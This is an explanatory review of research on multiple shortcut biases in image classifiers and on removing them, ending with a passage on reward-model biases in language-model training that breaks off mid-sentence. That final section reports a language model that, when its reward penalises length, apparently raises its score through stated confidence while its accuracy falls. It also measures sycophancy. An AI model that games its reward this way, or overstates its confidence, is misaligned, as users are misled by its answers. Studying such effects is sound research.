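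Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it classified many other things as cartons. Its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points, compared with 12 to 16 points for CLIP models. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

Networks trained on ImageNet use texture and background as well as the watermark, so Li and colleagues could check how a remedy for each bias affected the other two. They retrained only the network's final layer, adding altered copies of the training images. The first two columns of figures in the table measure reliance on the watermark. The texture column gives the loss of accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, and the background column gives the loss when objects appear on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds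 typical of their class. Lower is better throughout.

| Added training images | Accuracy lost to watermark | Rise on cartons | Texture loss | Background loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Restyled images | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one final layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
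| All three, separate final layers | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each of the three remedies reduces the bias it targets and does only slight harm on the others. Restyling raised the carton figure by six points, which is three images in a validation set with only 50 cartons, and raised the background loss by half a point. Li and colleagues count any increase as amplification, even one of 1%, and their table doesn't report variation between runs. These results are good evidence that each remedy does little to reduce the biases it doesn't target, but weak evidence that it makes them worse.

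Restyling had larger effects when the whole network was trained on restyled images. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* includes a ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet. This network relied more on the watermark to recognise cartons than one with standard training did. Its carton accuracy rose by 52 points when the watermark was present, compared with 40 for standard training. Its background loss was also larger, at 7.8 points instead of 5.5. But the watermark disturbed its other answers less, and its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.6 for standard training. Its accuracy was lower to begin with, at about 60%, but it also lost a smaller share of that accuracy.

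Restyling leaves the watermark usable as a shortcut, probably because it replaces surface patterns but keeps outlines, including those of written characters. In the published examples, large characters remain legible after restyling, and small transparent ones on a white background become easier to see. Changing the background doesn't help either, because the watermark lies across the carton.

### A separate final layer for each edit

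The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method, *Last Layer Ensemble*. It uses one shared network to compute features and several final layers to classify them. For ImageNet, one final layer trains on the original images, one on restyled images, one on images with changed backgrounds and one on watermarked images. A separate small classifier learns to recognise which kind of alteration an image has. For a new image, the method combines the four layers' predictions, giving more weight to a layer if the image resembles that layer's training images.

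The separate layers are meant to prevent one edit from undoing another, such as restyling that makes a watermark more visible. The table suggests that they help, particularly with texture and background. But a single final layer trained on all three kinds of edit already improves on standard training in every column, and it recovers nearly as much of the accuracy lost to the watermark as the separate layers do. Most of that recovery therefore comes from treating every known shortcut rather than from using separate layers.

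On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was unusual, 2.7 when the object was unusual and 5.9 when both were. Its accuracy with both unusual was about 91%, compared with 75% for Group DRO given labels for both biases. Last Layer Ensemble doesn't need bias labels for training, but its users must know how many biases there are and what form they take, and have an image edit for each. For UrbanCars, it also used exact outlines of the car and the object to cut them out, and validation images labelled for both biases to decide when to stop training.

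### When one shortcut hides another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the effect. It is a recent preprint by a single author, who states that AI assistants helped formulate the theorems, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments, so independent checks would be especially useful. Most of the theorems assume a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence from each feature.

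In the model, an image contains evidence from the object and from several shortcuts, which are independent of one another within each class. If a feature points to the correct label with probability ρ in the training data, its strength is

$$s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A feature's strength is about 3 if it is right 95% of the time, about 2 if it is right 88% of the time, about 1 if it is right 73% of the time, and exactly 0 if it is right half the time. Because the features are independent within each class, their contributions to the log-odds of the label add up, and logistic regression with enough data learns that sum.

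To *cover* a shortcut is to train on edited images in which it takes a random value. It then agrees with the label half the time, so its strength becomes zero and the classifier ignores it. For any group of test images in which the object is clear, the classifier's margin is

$$M=s_{\text{object}}+\sum_{\text{aligned}}s_j-\sum_{\text{conflicting}}s_j$$

where the sums include only uncovered shortcuts. The classifier gets the group right if M is positive and wrong otherwise.

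Suppose the object has strength 1, the background 3 and a watermark 2. The table gives the margin for each kind of test image.

| Test images | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues usual | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual background | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Unusual watermark | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both cues unusual | −4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

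Before anyone removes a shortcut, the classifier is right about images with an unusual watermark, because the object and background together outweigh the watermark, giving a margin of 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Covering the background leaves a margin of 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier now gets these images wrong. Yet the lowest margin in the table rises from −4 in the first column to −1 in the second, although the classifier still gets the worst case wrong.

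Covering a shortcut of strength s makes the model misclassify a group it had classified correctly exactly when the shortcut was aligned in that group and the group's margin was above zero but no more than s. The lowest margin over all groups always rises, so worst-group accuracy never falls. The model classifies every group correctly once the object is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, this requires covering both shortcuts. If the object had strength 2.5, covering the background alone would be enough, because the remaining shortcut has strength 2. Covering the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest edits.

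The classifier in this example gives the watermark the same weight before and after the background is removed. Its errors increase because the background no longer compensates, whereas Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. A larger loss on UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to rely more on the object beside the car. Alavi also analyses training data with no exceptions to any shortcut. In that case, strength depends on the size of a feature and the remaining weights can grow by a common factor, but the same rule for the margin applies.

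Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this account, since labelling one bias increased the loss from the other but reduced the loss when both were unusual. The fit is only approximate because Group DRO reweights images rather than editing them. Real shortcuts may also interact in ways that a sum leaves out. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, speculates that a single token, a small piece of the input, may contain information from several shortcuts. It also suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves such interactions for further study.

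### Tests on deep networks

Alavi tested the account on small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The shortcuts were much easier to use than the animals, and a network that could use only the animals reached about 73% accuracy. A network with standard training scored 99.2% on images with the training biases and 0.0% in the worst of the 16 groups.

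Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with all four shortcuts covered. Alavi trained networks with every other combination of covered shortcuts and measured how each group's accuracy changed when one more was covered. Of these 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had been aligned and a conflicting one remained.

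Covering an aligned shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose conflicting shortcuts were all covered already. The simple rule predicted no harm in these groups, since only helpful features remain. It assumes that the object always points to the right class, but the network mistakes some cats for dogs from the object alone, and the aligned shortcuts had been preventing those errors. Removing a bias can therefore lower accuracy even where no other shortcut misleads the network.

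The second test used birds pasted onto land or water, as in Waterbirds, with a transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second bias. The background matched the class 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. When Alavi covered the background, accuracy on birds with only an unusual watermark fell from 97.3% under standard training to 93.5%, while accuracy on birds with both cues unusual rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2% and raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%. With both covered, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%.

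The account also predicts the near match between 93.5% and 93.4%, because covering the background should not change how the network classifies a bird with an unusual watermark. The damage is much milder than in the worked example, where a whole group goes from correctly to incorrectly classified. The network in this test had been pretrained on ImageNet and could recognise most of the birds without the shortcuts.

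### Covering four shortcuts out of eight

Alavi then added four more artificial shortcuts to the cat and dog images, for a total of eight, and covered only the first four. On images where one or more of the other four, but none of the first four, conflicted with the label, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. These images form 15 groups, one for each combination of conflicting shortcuts. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 groups and rose significantly in none.

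This tests transfer more directly than most comparisons of debiasing methods, because it uses perfect edits and varies only which biases they cover. Knowing four of the biases exactly gave no protection against the other four. But the test includes only groups in which the four covered shortcuts had been helping the network. Covering them should reduce errors in pictures where shortcuts from both sets conflict with the label.

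The eight shortcuts are also independent within each class, so transfer between them is less likely than between correlated attributes, such as gender and beards in CelebA. The animals in Alavi's test are a weak cue. If a network recognized the object better, its performance would drop less when aligned shortcuts no longer helped it.

### Edits that change the object

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It starts with candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. A validator, usually another model, rejects edited images in which the object no longer matches its label. PEEL then measures how far each kind of edit shifts the classifier's scores and compares that shift with the effect of harmless edits, such as mirroring the picture. If an edit has a larger effect, PEEL checks a sample of the accepted images for damage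 to the object and retrains the classifier on edited images. It repeats these steps until no remaining edit has more effect than the harmless ones.

PEEL uses scores rather than predictions because a shortcut can affect a model's scores without changing its prediction. When eight shortcuts point to the same answer, changing one rarely changes the prediction because the other seven still favor that answer. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight.

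A validator's mistakes can undo the benefit. If an edit turns a waterbird into a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird", the image teaches the classifier to distrust the bird. For the linear model, Alavi derives the largest share of such bad edits that still leaves every group right:

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

Here p is how often the object indicates the right class, R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ converts a strength into a probability. An object of strength 2.5 indicates the right class 92.4% of the time. If a watermark of strength 2 remains uncovered, the limit is (0.924 − 0.881)/0.848, or about 5%. If every shortcut is covered, R is zero and the limit is 50%. Someone who knows only some of the biases therefore needs much more reliable edits than someone who knows them all.

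On the birds with watermarks, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Alavi had predicted limits of 10% for this case and 50% with both shortcuts covered, and both were too high. Correcting for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds gives limits of 3% and 21%, which fit the results, but he derived this correction after seeing the failure, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as bad edits increased, without the sharp limit of the linear model.

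The linear theory predicts an even worse result when every training example follows a shortcut that the debiasing method doesn't cover. A single bad edit can then make the classifier ignore the object. One real training example that conflicts with the shortcut prevents this.

Automatic validators make far more mistakes than these limits allow. Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change a classifier's answer and used CLIP to check them. In one experiment, CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal, and in another it accepted 92% of those that had altered the bird. In some accepted pictures, stripes had almost entirely replaced the cat or dog. With an existing text-guided image editor on Waterbirds, 64% of the edits accepted by a different validator had altered the bird.

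### Exact edits, generated edits and bias labels

Alavi compared PEEL with methods that receive bias labels, using two kinds of edit. Exact edits use the benchmark's own ingredients, such as the cut-out bird and the set of backgrounds. For generated edits, other models first describe how images that are hard for a classifier differ from those that are easy for it, and an image generator then produces the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on validation images balanced across groups. ShortcutProbe uses class labels for validation images but no bias labels. In Spawrious, the task is to identify a dog's breed, and the bias is location. The one-to-one version pairs each breed with one location, while the many-to-many version links several breeds with several locations.

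| Method | Birds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| Group DRO (labels) | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
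| DFR (labels) | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | – | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |

Exact edits beat the label-based methods wherever such edits are available, but they are close to a best case because the procedure that removes the bias is nearly the one that created it. Few people collecting ordinary photographs could separate object from background so cleanly. The rival methods were also run without tuning their settings. With generated edits, PEEL improves on standard training on five of the six datasets, but the best label-based method beats it on all except many-to-many Spawrious. ShortcutProbe, which uses no edits, does better than generated edits on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA.

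The UrbanCars column also helps explain the 20.0% that Sarridis and colleagues measured for Group DRO, which they blamed on the dataset's two biases. Alavi got 20.0% from standard training and 80.5% from Group DRO with labels for both biases, and Li and colleagues' figures imply about 75% for Group DRO when both cues are unusual. Having two biases is therefore not enough to make Group DRO fail, and the low score probably came from how Sarridis and colleagues trained it.

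Generated edits work less well than exact ones mainly because they often fail to change the shortcut. Alavi let the generator repaint only the area outside objects so that it would not alter them. This limited object damage to at most 0.3% of edited training images, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background. Some edits, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to change it. None of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark.

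On UrbanCars, repainting the background often removed the object beside the car. In the first full run, the loss on unusual objects shrank from 10.1 to 2.8 points, while the loss on unusual backgrounds grew from 8.3 to 12.1. The edit was meant to reduce the background bias but mostly reduced the object bias, which is the reverse of the usual Whac-A-Mole effect, where the targeted bias shrinks and another grows.

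The procedure clearly failed on CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the bias is gender, which an editor can't replace as a separate layer of the picture. In one run, the procedure correctly identified gender as a possible bias, but the check on accepted edits rejected the direct change because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have altered the hair colour or the person. It kept only edits involving beards and a sports stadium, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. In the other two runs, no edit passed the check. As with ReBias on this dataset, the bias is hard to separate from the label, and knowing the form of a bias helps only if a method can act on it without affecting the label.

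Results differed on a language task. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where cues such as shared words mislead. Standard training scored 59.0%, against 50% for guessing. Training on all 12 kinds of rewritten sentence raised the score modestly, to 64.7%. Three methods that first selected which rewrites to use had no advantage, scoring between 62.3% and 62.8%. Choosing edits matters more when some of them are harmful. On the birds with watermarks, random edits from a library that also contained swapped birds gave 76.3% in the worst group, about 22 points below selected edits.

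## Finding the biases automatically before removing them

PEEL can start from edits that a model proposes, but it can act only on biases that an image editor can change. Other methods also start without a named bias, but they look for candidates in the data or the trained network and reduce their influence without editing images. MAVias, which did well in the VB-Mitigator comparison, lists its candidates as words. DebiAN, Partition-and-Debias and a 2026 method based on gradients represent them as groups of images or as features inside a network, so they might catch a bias that has no name.

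### From photographs to words

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues) first runs every training image through RAM, an existing image-tagging model with a vocabulary of 4,585 words. In one of the paper's examples, RAM tags an ImageNet-9 photograph labelled "dog" with *armchair, black, chair, couch, dog, neckband, pillow, red, sit* and *white*.

GPT-4o, a large language model, then sorts the tags. It receives the class name and 100 tags at a time, and returns those that belong to the object itself, such as its parts, defining features and essential behaviour. MAVias treats the rest as possible biases. For the dog, these include the furniture, the neckband and the dog's colours. The prompt lists backgrounds, lighting, textures and most colours as irrelevant. Nobody has to name the biases in a particular data set, but whoever writes the prompt still decides in general what counts as a bias.

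Next, OpenCLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space, converts a phrase such as "a photo of armchair, black, chair" into a single vector. A small extra layer turns this vector into features like those the classifier computes from the image. Both sets of features go through the same final layer, and training uses the sum of the resulting class scores:

$$z=z_{\text{main}}+z_{\text{tag}}$$

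Suppose there are two classes and the main network has learned nothing yet. If the tag score for the correct class is 3 higher than for the wrong one, the combined probability of the correct class is 95%, and the gradient on its score is 0.05. If it is 3 lower, the gradient is 0.95. The main network therefore learns mostly from images whose tags are misleading. BAdd, from the same group, does something similar with features of labelled biases. After training, MAVias drops the tag scores, so new images need no tags.

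An additional term in the loss keeps the two sets of scores in proportion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\tfrac12\big(\lVert z_{\text{main}}\rVert-\lambda\lVert z_{\text{tag}}\rVert\big)^2$$

Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 93.7% to 89.4%. Sarridis and colleagues recommend a smaller λ for more strongly biased data and chose a different value for each data set, so it helps to know roughly how strong the bias is.

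### MAVias on known and unlisted biases

The table compares MAVias with other methods on biases named in advance. For CelebA, it reports accuracy on conflicting images; for Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group; and for UrbanCars, which has two biases, accuracy when both cues are unusual. The UrbanCars column is calculated from the accuracies and losses in the supplement to *MAVias* (2024).

| Method | Knowledge used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
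| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCon+BBal | Labels | 87.2% | – | – |
| FLAC | Network that detects the bias | 88.7% | – | – |
| Group DRO | Labels | – | 90.6% | 75.2% |
| BAdd | Labels | – | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Form | – | – | 90.8% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 81.2% | – | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | None | – | 86.7% | 55.8% |
| MAVias | None; guesses biases from tags | 87.1% | 93.7% | 86.1% |

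FLAC still beats MAVias on CelebA, and Last Layer Ensemble, which uses an image edit for each bias, beats it by almost five points on UrbanCars. MAVias leads slightly on Waterbirds. The rivals' figures come from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. MAVias loses little on these data sets by not being given the bias in advance, but the biases also have ordinary names like *lake*, *forest*, *man* and *hydrant*.

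MAVias also lists attributes that these benchmarks don't label. On CelebA, it found smiles, selfies, dresses and ties along with gender. On Waterbirds, it found that waterbirds are often flying and landbirds are often perching.

To test such unlisted biases, Sarridis and colleagues selected the tags where a standard network's accuracy on images with that tag was higher than its overall accuracy. They split each class into images with at least one of these tags and images with none. MAVias had a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% on CelebA, 75.4% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on UrbanCars. Just Train Twice, the best of the other methods on all three datasets, had 31.5%, 64.7% and 69.0%.

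These leads are larger than in most of the tests with named biases, but the test favors MAVias. The test groups come from MAVias's own tags, so the test measures robustness to the same attributes that MAVias used in training. The worst group may also be tiny. On Waterbirds, four other methods scored 30.0%, 35.0%, 37.5% and 37.5%, which are all possible averages for five runs on a group of eight pictures.

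ImageNet-9 gives better evidence because its test images don't depend on the tags. When a black rectangle covered the object, a standard network still named the right class 35.2% of the time. The rate was 21.8% for MAVias, and the lowest rate among the other methods was 29.7%. Guessing among nine classes would give about 11%. MAVias therefore relies much less on the background. With random backgrounds, though, it barely beat spectral decoupling, as in the VB-Mitigator comparison.

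On objects shown alone against a black background, MAVias scored 91.9%, compared with 93.1% for standard training. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the standard network benefits from biases in the object itself, such as its colour. *Brown*, *white* and *black* are among the ten main irrelevant tags for dogs, so MAVias discourages the network from using colours that dogs tend to have.

### Groups that a classifier treats unequally

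Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, look for biases through their effect on the classifier. If a network recognises women with long hair more often than women with short hair, it violates *equal opportunity*, which requires equal accuracy within a class for both values of an attribute. Their method, DebiAN, trains a second network, the *discoverer*, to split the images of one class into two groups that violate this requirement as much as possible. The discoverer minimises

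$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EOV}}=-\log\left|\bar P_{+}-\bar P_{-}\right|$$

where the two averages are the classifier's mean probability for the correct class in each group. Suppose the classifier gives four photographs of women probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, and only the first two show long hair. Splitting them by hair gives averages of 0.925 and 0.55, and a loss of about 1. Pairing the first photograph with the last gives 0.725 and 0.75, and a loss of 3.7. The discoverer therefore learns to split by hair.

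A further term penalises groups of unequal size, since the discoverer could otherwise put every image into one group. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse, and training alternates between the two networks.

Li and colleagues tested DebiAN on digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right. In training, the left colour matched the digit 99% of the time and the right colour 95%. The last column gives the average across the four kinds of test image.

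| Method | Both colours usual | Only right unusual | Only left unusual | Both unusual | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 100% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| EIIL | 100% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% | 69.7% |
| DebiAN | 100% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% |

The biased network in Learning from Failure detected the left colour perfectly and the right colour no better than chance. The method removed the left colour's influence, but its main network then relied on the right colour. DebiAN's discoverer detected both colours early in training, distinguishing usual from unusual colours with about 60% to 70% accuracy.

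But finding both biases was not enough to remove them. DebiAN still got five in six digits wrong when both colours were unusual. When the left colour was unusual, its accuracy was 60 points higher with a usual right colour than with an unusual one. By the end of training, the discoverer could no longer detect either colour. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier being less biased by then, but the 60-point difference shows that a strong bias can remain when the discoverer detects none.

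In photographs, the discoverer found differences that few people would have thought to label. A network that classified gender was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible, even if the hair was long. A scene classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants. DebiAN doesn't name these attributes, so a person has to compare the two groups of pictures and work out how they differ. Debiasing the scene classifier only raised its accuracy on a different collection of scenes from 79.3% to 80.0%.

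### Several experts at different depths

Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) argue in *Partition-and-Debias* that DebiAN's split into two groups can represent only one dominant bias at a time. They try to handle an unknown number of biases by dividing them according to where they appear in a network. They trained a ResNet-18 to name digits in images with seven biases, including texture, digit size and an added letter, then tested which attributes a simple classifier could read from each of the network's four blocks. Texture was easiest to read from the first block, position and size from the last, and the remaining attributes from the third.

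Partition-and-Debias therefore puts an *expert* after each block. Each expert has one classifier trained to learn the bias and another trained to avoid it, with the same generalised cross-entropy and example weights as Learning from Failure. A penalty pushes neighbouring experts to make different predictions about the bias. The method also recombines bias features and object features from different images, and a final layer, the *gate*, weighs the four debiased predictions.

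When each of the seven attributes matched the digit 95% of the time, Partition-and-Debias reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for standard training, 46.5% for DebiAN and 35.2% for Learning from Failure. Li and colleagues also varied the number of biases from one to seven. Partition-and-Debias performed best in every case, although its accuracy dropped when there were more than four biases.

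Most of this gain seems to come from placing experts at several depths, whether or not they identify biases. A version with experts at every block but without the example weights, the diversity penalty or the recombined features scored 67.5%. With all the experts at the last block, accuracy was 52.1%. The extra experts helped less on datasets with fewer biases. The method and standard training both scored 74.3% on faces labelled young or old, with gender and glasses as biases.

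Partition-and-Debias can be used without knowing how many biases there are, but it doesn't count or list them. The number of experts is fixed at four, and one expert can handle several biases. Heat maps for photographs of climbers suggest that one expert detected background texture and another detected snowy slopes, but a person had to interpret the maps.

### Probing a network that is already trained

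All of these methods train a new classifier. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) instead look for biases in a network whose parameters stay fixed. This requires a separate set of images with class labels, but not bias labels.

For each class, they take small patches from the images that the network assigns to it and record the activations just before the final classifier. They then approximate the table of activations A, with one row per patch, as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

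$$A\approx UW^{\top}$$

Each column of W is a *concept*, for example open water, and U records how strongly each patch contains it. Next, they take the images that the network misclassified and change their activations a slightly in the direction that reduces the loss L:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here d is the size of the step. When the network misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the picture already shows a waterbird's body, so the step mostly adds the missing water. When it misclassifies a landbird on water as a waterbird, the step removes the water. A concept's bias score is the average of two changes after the step: the increase in the share of misclassified waterbirds in which the concept is active, and the decrease in that share among misclassified landbirds. If water goes from being active in 10% to 80% of the misclassified waterbirds and from 90% to 30% of the misclassified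 landbirds, its score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65.

Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with scores above 0.55 as biases and subtract them from the activations of new images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Random concepts removed | None | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Identified concepts removed | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |
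| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The last three rows come from earlier work with ResNet-50, while the frozen network for Waterbirds is a smaller ResNet-18. Network size probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the gap is even wider on CelebA (27 to 35 points), where both sides used ResNet-50. The other methods also retrain all or part of the network, so the difference doesn't measure the value of bias labels alone.

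The method uses no bias labels when it runs, but Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold by checking it against known biases on coloured digits and Waterbirds. They then used it without further tuning on CelebA, where the concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent hair length, lips and eye make-up. Gender is spread over the whole face, so it is hard to isolate with a method that works on patches.

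Identifying a bias also didn't guarantee that removing it would help. On the coloured digits, the concepts matched the colours well, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when the images used to find them had the same bias as the training data. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network's features for colour and shape overlap.

### Biases that have no name

MAVias works only if RAM's vocabulary includes a word for the bias. When Sarridis and colleagues cut that vocabulary to 10%, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 78.1%. With 30% of the words it was 91.1%, and with half of them there was no loss. Water has many names, so *pond* or *sea* can replace *lake*, but a bias with only one suitable word, or none, has no such substitute.

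Some low-level features have names. The supplement to *MAVias* lists irrelevant tags such as *fur*, *stripe*, *knit* and *foggy*, and GPT-4o is instructed to reject textures and lighting. MAVias might therefore catch a coarse texture or a layer of fog. It would miss a finer difference, such as one between two kinds of fur, if both got the same tag.

Sensor noise and compression are less likely to appear. The published lists for UrbanCars contain objects, places, actions, colours and weather, but no terms for noise, blur or compression. This is weak evidence, since nobody added such a bias to UrbanCars. A stronger reason for doubt is that the tag scores in MAVias depend only on the words. Even if OpenCLIP could detect compression in a picture, that information would not reach the tag scores unless RAM had named the compression or something correlated with it.

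Sarridis and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ramos and colleagues on the traces that cameras and image processing leave in visual encoders, so they are aware of this kind of shortcut, but none of their four data sets was built to test for it.

MAVias can also misjudge things that do have names. GPT-4o found only 72% to 79% of the tags that a manual check marked as relevant, and MAVias treats the ones it missed as biases. The tags labeled irrelevant include *goose* for waterbirds and *headlight* for urban cars. Such mistakes may do little harm when an image has many other tags. With four smaller language models in place of GPT-4o, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 91.9% and 93.6%.

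DebiAN and Partition-and-Debias don't depend on a vocabulary, and one experiment tested both on a bias that is hard to describe. Li and colleagues, who developed Partition-and-Debias, combined chest X-rays from two collections so that most pneumonia images came from one and most images with no finding came from the other. They call this link "not tangible", and neither method received source labels. When source and diagnosis matched 95% of the time, Partition-and-Debias scored 60.7% and DebiAN 60.0%, compared with 56.8% for standard training.

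Those gains are small, since four points on a 500-image test set is about 20 X-rays. With a weaker bias, Learning from Failure scored exactly 55.4% in all three runs, which suggests that it gave every X-ray the same diagnosis. If so, even 60.7% is only about five points better than what a model could score without looking at the image.

A method that doesn't name the biases it finds may also pick up things that aren't biases. DebiAN's discoverer can use any visible difference between images that are easy for the classifier and images that are hard for it, which could include blur or an awkward pose. With MAVias, a person can read the list and delete *goose* before training starts, but with DebiAN they would have to spot the difference by comparing two groups of pictures, and they might not see a slight difference in sensor noise.

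## Removing one bias from a language model and measuring the others

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, so errors in the scores can become errors in its behaviour. People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one, partly because it often contains more information, and the reward model learns to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing.

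Length is therefore a bias attribute with a well-known form. But correcting for it differs from correcting for colour in a fixed set of digit images, because the language model keeps writing new answers as it trains. After length is corrected, the language model can still raise its score through anything else the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone.

### A penalty on long answers

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length during training and measured what happened to other features. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. From each score they subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the answer:

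$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and n_tok is the answer's length in tokens. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 170-token answer loses 13.6.

Lamparth and colleagues trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, here four of up to 256 tokens each, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They ran 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and tested the resulting models on new questions. For the open questions, they asked each model to answer and state the probability that its answer was right.

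| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

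The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but at λ = 8 the model's accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and its confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty changed neither open-question accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty probably caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* because they believe training began to raise the score through confidence instead of length. It resembles the Whac-A-Mole effect in images.

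The explanation is plausible. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and earlier work found that reward models score an answer higher when a higher confidence figure follows it. But the evidence is stronger for a loss of accuracy than for a rise in confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for four. Perhaps the penalty simply damaged the model's open answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the model refused to answer more often.

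The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are at or near the limit of statistical significance. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, did not clearly change. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8.

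### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Most tests of reward models use answers collected beforehand. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, reports that a standard reward model preferred answers with bold type 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. The paper's method brought both figures close to 50%. This is good evidence that the corrected reward model no longer favours bold type or lists in those answers, but a language model trained on the corrected scores will write different answers, which the test doesn't cover.

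What it writes depends on the model it was before training. Training of this kind aims for

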